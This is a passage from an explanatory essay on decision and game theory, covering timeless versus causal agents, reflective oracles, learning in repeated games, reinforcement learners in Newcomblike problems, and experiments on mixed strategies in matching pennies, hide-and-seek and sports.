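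These agents follow CDT, because each holds the other players' strategies fixed while comparing her own options. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of herself, and each can cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so two identical CDT agents both defect and get $1 each. Timeless agents who know that they are identical cooperate and get $2 each. A reflective oracle makes mutual prediction consistent, but it doesn't specify what would follow if a timeless agent's computation returned something else.

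### Agents that learn about one another

The players in these games know what game they are playing. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applied reflective oracles to agents that have to learn how others behave over a long series of moves.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that play in a repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player starts with beliefs that give positive probability to what the others will actually do, updates those beliefs as the game goes on, and always makes the choice that looks best. They called this positive probability a grain of truth.

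The difficulty is finding a set of strategies for the players to consider. The set has to contain each player's best reply to her beliefs. Otherwise, her opponents may be wrong to consider only the strategies in it. In the repeated version of the game above, one small set works. Each strategy in it cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply is always another strategy of this kind. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the set.

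Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. This set contains every strategy that an ordinary program can compute, and also the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Agents can therefore allow for opponents as sophisticated as themselves. Leike and colleagues prove that agents who know one another's strategies can all play optimally at the same time, even in situations that never come up.

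Agents who don't know the game may still fail to learn it. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second could do better by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each began with a strong belief that departing from its habit would lead to disaster, so neither ever tries anything else.

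Leike and colleagues prove that agents avoid this trap if they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Over time, the probability that each agent is playing almost as well as it could against the others approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later reported that the 2016 work had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They solve it for repeated games that the players know, if the players share a reflective oracle.

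No program can do the work of such an oracle. If one could, Contrary would run it to estimate how likely the oracle is to answer yes about Contrary. It would then go west with certainty if the estimate was at least one half, and east otherwise. The oracle would have to give the correct answer with certainty, but Contrary would always do the opposite of what the oracle answered.

A program can still approximate a reflective oracle. In Leike and colleagues' method, the program has a list of all possible questions. At stage *k* it proposes answers to the first *k* questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It then runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps each and rejects any answers that conflict with the results. If it can't extend its answers to the next stage, it goes back and tries others. Its answers eventually converge to those of a true reflective oracle, but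 nobody can tell in general how close a particular answer is at a given stage. For any stage, a version of Contrary with enough time to run the approximation that far can do the opposite of what the approximation predicts. A late enough stage will predict that version correctly, but that version won't have time to run the approximation to that stage.

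## What game theory says about opponents who want to surprise

Death, the Frustrater and Newcomb's predictor know far more about the agent than she knows about them. Opponents in tennis or poker are more evenly matched. Each tries to predict the other and to be hard to predict.

Game theorists analyse such contests by looking for an equilibrium. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe equilibrium as the result of two assumptions: each player correctly predicts the other's strategy, and each chooses the best strategy given that prediction. In matching pennies, each player then shows heads with probability 1/2. Neither can tell which side the other will show next, but both know the probabilities. If one player shows heads five times in a row, the other has seen a 1-in-32 event but has learned nothing new about that player's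 strategy.

An equilibrium opponent can therefore surprise her only through the outcome of a random choice whose probabilities she already knows, as with the roll of a die. If he shows heads with a higher probability than she expected, the players are not in equilibrium.

### Two timeless agents with opposite roles

Suppose both players are timeless agents with the same program. One wins a dollar if the pennies match, and the other wins a dollar if they differ. We can use the 2010 rule to work out what they do, but the answer depends on how we draw the link between the players.

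Neither player should assume that the other will do the same thing, because the program they both run takes the player's role as an input and can give different outputs for different roles. If each did assume it, she would expect to win $1 by showing heads, while he would expect to lose $1 by showing either side and to break even by tossing a coin. The program would then return "heads" for her and "toss a coin" for him, which contradicts the assumption.

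A better assumption is that each can follow the other's reasoning. If her computation returned "heads", he would work that out and show tails. He could exploit any other bias in the same way, so she tosses a fair coin, and he does too for the same reason. This is the ordinary equilibrium, and two timeless agents make no more money in it than anyone else. Cooperating gained them a dollar each in the earlier game because both could do better than they would by both defecting, but in matching pennies one player's gain is always the other's loss.

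TDT gives a player a better reason to toss a coin than causal decision theory does. If her opponent shows heads half the time, a causal agent who holds his probabilities fixed values heads, tails and a coin toss at $0 each, so she has no reason to prefer the toss. A timeless agent values showing heads for certain at −$1, because he would have foreseen it. If he tosses a coin out of habit, without following her reasoning, the timeless agent no longer has this reason to toss and can show either side.

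The two copies also need different random numbers. If they share a seed and use it in the same way, their pennies always match and she wins every round. He could reverse his result, but she could follow that reasoning and reverse hers, and their pennies would match again.

### Payoffs that depend on what people expect

In an ordinary game, payoffs depend on what the players do, which isn't enough to describe the girl who takes whichever flavor her mother doesn't expect. If she values lemon more than strawberry, she takes lemon even when her mother expects it. If she values them equally, she has no reason to prefer either. No fixed values for the two flavors would make her want lemon only when her mother expects strawberry.

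If the mother has to name a flavor, we can treat the naming as her move, and the game becomes matching pennies. But often an observer only forms an opinion. For such cases, Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*, introduced games in which payoffs can depend on the players' beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, extended the theory, which can also cover emotions, concern for other people's opinions, and reciprocity that depends on intentions. In *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) concede that the general theory provides little guidance on how to model any particular motive.

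Suppose a woman is choosing a birthday present for her husband and cares only about surprising him. Act A is to buy concert tickets and act B is to buy a watch. Let *x* be the probability he gives to the tickets. Then A is worth 1 − *x* to her and B is worth *x*.

- If *x* is below ½, she prefers the tickets and buys them for certain, so a correct husband would have had *x* = 1.
- If *x* is above ½, she buys the watch for certain, so a correct husband would have had *x* = 0.
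- If *x* is exactly ½, both presents are worth ½ to her, and she can buy each with probability ½.

Only *x* = ½ is an equilibrium, for the same reason that 50% was the only possible self-fulfilling forecast for the strict contrarian. She never achieves complete surprise, which would be worth 1, but she can always achieve a partial surprise worth ½.

A husband who uses timeless decision theory and wants to forecast his wife's choice has to decide whether it depends on his reasoning. In this example, she knows him well enough to work out his forecast, and his penalty is the square of his error.

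| He gives the tickets | She buys | His penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | tickets | 0.64 |
| 40% | tickets | 0.36 |
| 50% | either | 0.25 |
| 60% | watch | 0.36 |
| 80% | watch | 0.64 |

The husband chooses 50%, because any other output of his computation would lead his wife to buy the gift he expects less. But she may be reacting to what she thinks husbands generally expect. If she believes most of them would expect tickets, she buys the watch whatever her own husband expects. Her choice then doesn't depend on his computation, and he can confidently predict the watch. A person who wants to surprise is hard to predict only if she has a fairly accurate idea of what the predictor expects.

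When the timeless agent is the one buying the present, she may depart from the equilibrium. Suppose that surprising him with tickets is worth twice as much, so that A is worth 2(1 − *x*) and B is still worth *x*. These are equal at *x* = ⅔, so in equilibrium she buys the tickets two times in three and averages ⅔. Now suppose her husband's expectations follow her actual probabilities, so that *x* = *p*, where *p* is her chance of buying the tickets. Her average is

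*p* × 2(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *p* = 3*p*(1 − *p*)

This reaches its maximum of ¾ at *p* = ½. At that point the tickets look twice as good as the watch, so a causal agent would be tempted to buy them every time. The timeless agent isn't, because if her computation always returned "tickets", her husband would expect them and they would be worth nothing.

### Learning about someone who is learning about you

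An equilibrium requires correct predictions, so players who don't start with them must learn them. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows that this learning works if each player's initial beliefs give some probability to what the other will actually do. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) found that players who start with diverse beliefs may be unable to meet this condition. In many repeated games, if each player's beliefs are suitably diverse and each does what looks best, each chooses a strategy to which the other gave zero probability.

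In matching pennies, for example, suppose each player thinks that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a coin every round. The best plan is to watch what the other shows in the first round and bet that they will keep showing it, but this plan is not one of the three. Say both show heads first. She wants to match, so she keeps showing heads, while he wants to differ, so he switches to tails for good and wins every later round. Because she has seen both heads and tails from him, she concludes that he is tossing a coin, and no run of tails, however long, can change her mind.

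Adding more strategies to the list doesn't help if the list remains what Nachbar calls neutral. A neutral list doesn't depend on the payoffs and treats the two players alike. If it contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. It may include random strategies, but for each one it must also include a deterministic strategy that always makes a move the random one could have made. The list of strategies that finite programs can carry out is neutral.

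For any deterministic strategy on her list, he has a reply that beats it in every round, and this reply is on his list because it is hardly more complicated. She could break even by tossing a coin, so if she still thinks her strategy is best, she must be too sure he won't use the winning reply to learn to expect it, even while losing to it. Therefore, either her beliefs don't allow her to learn every strategy on his list, or her best strategy is not on her own list. Random strategies don't avoid this, because a random strategy is best only if every deterministic strategy it might select is also best.

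In many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this holds however much the players care about the future. In others, Nachbar proves it for players who are impatient enough. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to learn each other's best strategies, not every strategy on a list. He shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where the players want to be predictable.

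Nachbar argues that a strong version of the natural principle "whatever is best for me, I should consider possible for my opponent" is paradoxical. Two timeless copies seem to follow the principle without difficulty when they both toss coins, but they know the game and each other's program before they start, so they already have the correct expectations that Nachbar's players were supposed to acquire by playing.

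Foster and Young make the players uncertain about each other's payoffs as well. In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies land. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

Suppose the first ten rounds lead B to think that A will show heads with probability 12.7%. B has a reason to choose at random only if heads and tails are equally good for her at exactly that probability. Her preferences could lie anywhere within a range, so the chance that they make the two sides equally good at exactly 12.7% is zero. The same is true of every other forecast she might form from the history of play. So she always chooses one side outright, and so does A. In matching pennies, two definite choices can't both be best replies to accurate forecasts, so in every round at least one player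 is badly wrong about what the other intends.

That argument assumes that the players don't think ahead. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who do, under these conditions:

- the game is close to a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium of that game gives each option some probability
- chance shifts each payoff slightly before play begins, and players see only their own payoffs
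- both players are perfectly rational and forecast each other only from observed moves

Then, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't fall to zero, however long the game lasts. The theorem holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn.

The standard for prediction here is demanding. If A forecasts 50% and B has already settled on heads, A is counted as wrong by half, even though A may have had no way to do better. B's exact tastes determine her choice but are hidden from A, like the seed of a random number generator. An outside observer might still find that each side comes up about half the time. In a simple learning rule called fictitious play, each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past choices as if a biased coin had produced them. Nachbar notes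 that in matching pennies both players come to believe that the other is choosing at random, when typically neither is.

A timeless agent can avoid this result only if she knows more about her opponent than his moves. If she has his program and payoffs, she can reason about what he will conclude. She can't tell from a record of heads and tails alone which computation produced it, and TDT gives her no better way to find out.

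### Learners that don't reason about the predictor

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied agents that learn purely from reward. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates from experience how much reward each act brings and increasingly favours the acts with the highest estimates. In their environments, rewards depend on both the act the learner takes and its policy, which is the probability it gives each act. In one of their examples, other drivers who know that a type of self-driving car rarely takes risks may cut in front of such cars more often, whatever a particular car does that day.

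Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every act it still takes is the best one given that policy. If another act paid more, the estimates would eventually show this and the learner would change its policy. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate for every act, including those the learner rarely takes, and that in the end it almost always takes an act with the highest estimate.

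In their version of Newcomb's problem, the million is worth 10 and the thousand is worth 5. At any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. The learner can therefore settle only on taking both, which earns 5, even though always taking one would earn 10. A learner that stops experimenting might settle on one box, because it would never learn that taking both earns more.

In their version of Death in Damascus, survival is worth 10, and Death chooses his city by an independent draw with the learner's own probabilities, like Armstrong's Average Death. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and averages 5. But some learners can't reach it. Suppose a learner goes to the city with the higher estimate 99% of the time and tries the other 1% of the time. Death then does the same, and the learner survives only when exactly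 one of them goes to the less favoured city. This happens with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, so the learner averages 0.2. Even if it changes its favourite often enough to spend half the days of a year in each city, Death will still catch it on nearly all of them.

A softmax learner does better. It chooses between acts with probabilities that depend on how far apart their estimated values are, and it becomes more sensitive to small differences as a "temperature" setting falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 runs at each of many cooling rates, the learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

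In other problems, the learners never settle. A possible example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, where the penalty for a loss is ten times the reward for a win. In the experiments, a learner that usually chose the option it rated highest kept cycling through all three, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect that it never settles but have not proved it.

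A learner that settles may still settle on the wrong policy. Against Average Death with the $200 fare, the ratifiable policy is to flee 40% of the time, although fleeing 45% of the time earns more. A learner that fled 45% of the time would start to flee less, because at that rate staying in Damascus earns more than fleeing. A timeless agent compares whole policies, so she can keep fleeing 45% of the time.

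### People who play once

In equilibrium, a player chooses her probabilities to leave her opponent with no better option, so they depend on his payoffs. People seem to find this unnatural. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 students play three versions of matching pennies once each for money. One student in each pair chose Top or Bottom, and the other chose Left or Right. In the basic version, the first student earned 80 cents and the second earned 40 for Top-Left or Bottom-Right, and these amounts were swapped for the other two outcomes. The other two versions changed only what the first student earned for Top-Left.

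| First player's prize for Top-Left | Chose Top | Top in equilibrium | Chose Left | Left in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 50% | 80% | 90.9% |

The second player's payoffs never changed, so the first player should have chosen Top half the time in every version. Almost all first players chose Top when its prize was large and avoided it when the prize was small. The second players mostly anticipated this. In the 320-cent version, choosing Right earned them an average of 78.4 cents, compared with 60 in equilibrium.

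But the first players did not lose by being predictable, because 16% of the second players chose Left anyway. Against all the second players, Top earned an average of 84.8 cents and Bottom earned 73.6. If every second player had chosen Right, Top would have earned only 40.

A timeless first player wouldn't necessarily choose Top half the time either. If the second player can foresee her probabilities but not her actual choice, she can do better by choosing Top 49% of the time. Left is then slightly better for him, so he chooses it, and she averages 0.49 × 320 + 0.51 × 40 = 177.2 cents, far more than the 75 she gets in equilibrium. This works because he loses only 40 cents when she wins her large prize, so he will choose Left as long as he wins slightly more often than not.

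He might be a timeless agent with a similar plan. If he chose Left slightly more than 12.5% of the time, Top would be her better choice, and he would average almost 75 cents if she responded by always choosing it. If both carry out their plans, neither responds to the other, and they average about 75 and 60 cents, as in equilibrium. This resembles the number game, where a player does well by effectively choosing first. TDT doesn't determine which of two timeless agents does so.

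People are also predictable because some options stand out. In experiments by Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and others, one person hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and another person searched one box. In equilibrium, both choose each box 25% of the time. But both hiders and seekers chose the third box more often than any other, and seekers chose it more often than hiders did. The seekers therefore found the prize more often than in equilibrium.

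Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal attraction*, explain this with a level-*k* model, in which people reason only a few steps from a simple starting point. Their level-0 player is drawn to the conspicuous boxes, which they take to be the B and the two end As. A level-1 hider expects a seeker like that and hides in the middle A. A level-2 seeker expects a level-1 hider and looks there. A level-3 hider expects that seeker and hides somewhere else. If most people stop after two or three steps, hiders and seekers are both drawn to the middle A.

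The level-k model depends heavily on which boxes stand out. Wolff's *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model* (2017) reports four experiments that measured this, and the model did not explain people's choices with any of the measurements. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues objected that one description of level-0 players could not explain behavior in both hide-and-seek and coordination games that use the same labels. Crawford replied in *"Fatal attraction" and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames*.

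A hider who knows about the habit can use it, whatever explains it. If 40% of seekers look in the middle A, for example, then no more than 20% look in at least one of the other three boxes. If a timeless hider thinks seekers are following a habit, she can treat those figures as fixed and hide in that box. But if the seekers may be reasoning as she is, choosing that box would lead them to it too, so she should go back to choosing at random.

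### People who play many times

People who play repeatedly can correct such habits, but their opponents can also study their past choices. In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, O'Neill (1987) had 25 pairs of people each play a card game 105 times. In each round, both players showed an ace, a two, a three or a joker, and the winner got a nickel. The first player won if both showed jokers or if they showed different number cards, and the second player won otherwise. In equilibrium, both players show the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time.

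On average, people came very close to these figures, and the two sides won almost exactly as often as the theory predicts. But individuals varied more than they should have under the theory. One player showed the joker only 16% of the time, and another showed it 72% of the time. The second player's opponent showed a joker in only a third of the rounds. He won 83% of those rounds but just 42% overall. He could have won about 72% by showing the joker every time, if his opponent had not reacted.

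Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined O'Neill's data and found less support for equilibrium play than he had. Players' choices depended on their own earlier choices, and several players also responded to their opponents' past moves. Against an equilibrium opponent, past moves contain no useful information, so Brown and Rosenthal infer that the players did not believe they were facing one. They found no sign that players came closer to equilibrium with experience.

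Professional athletes have more practice and more to gain. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, studied first serves in ten important tennis matches between top male players. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses which. They illustrate the server's chances of winning the point with made-up but realistic numbers.

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
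|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver leans left two thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points whichever direction he serves. If one direction won more points, the server should use it more often. Observers can't see which way the receiver guessed, but they can check whether serves in the two directions win equally often.

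Over 3,026 serves, servers won at nearly the same rate in both directions, taking 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. Walker and Wooders divided the matches into 40 sets of serves, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. The win rates for the two directions differed significantly in only one set, when chance would produce about two. The same test on O'Neill's 50 players found a significant difference for ten of them, when chance would produce two or three. The test could have missed small errors by the receivers. If all the receivers had leaned left half the time instead of two thirds, the test would have had a 58% chance of detecting it.

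The servers were less good at avoiding patterns. They switched between left and right more often than a random process would, as people usually do when they try to behave randomly. If the serves had been random, the chance of a deviation this large across all the sets would have been about one in a thousand. O'Neill's players also switched too often, and their play was even less random.

Such a habit may survive because opponents gain little by exploiting it. In the example above, the server should aim left 53% of the time. Suppose that after serving left he does so again only 45% of the time. A receiver who noticed this and always leaned right on the next point would reduce the server's chance of winning it from 65% to 62.5%. The receiver would need a long record to be sure of the pattern, and the server could change it.

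Later work on sport mostly supports these findings. *Nash at Wimbledon* used a much larger set of serves and found that women's results fit the theory somewhat less well than men's, but far better than those of O'Neill's players. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that professional footballers were equally successful with each direction of penalty kick, and that their choices did not depend on their earlier ones. Penalty takers may find this independence easier to achieve than servers, because they usually have much longer to forget their last choice. A goalkeeper who saved 99% of these footballers' kicks, like the one in Lu's example, could not have done so by studying the order in which they had kicked left and right.
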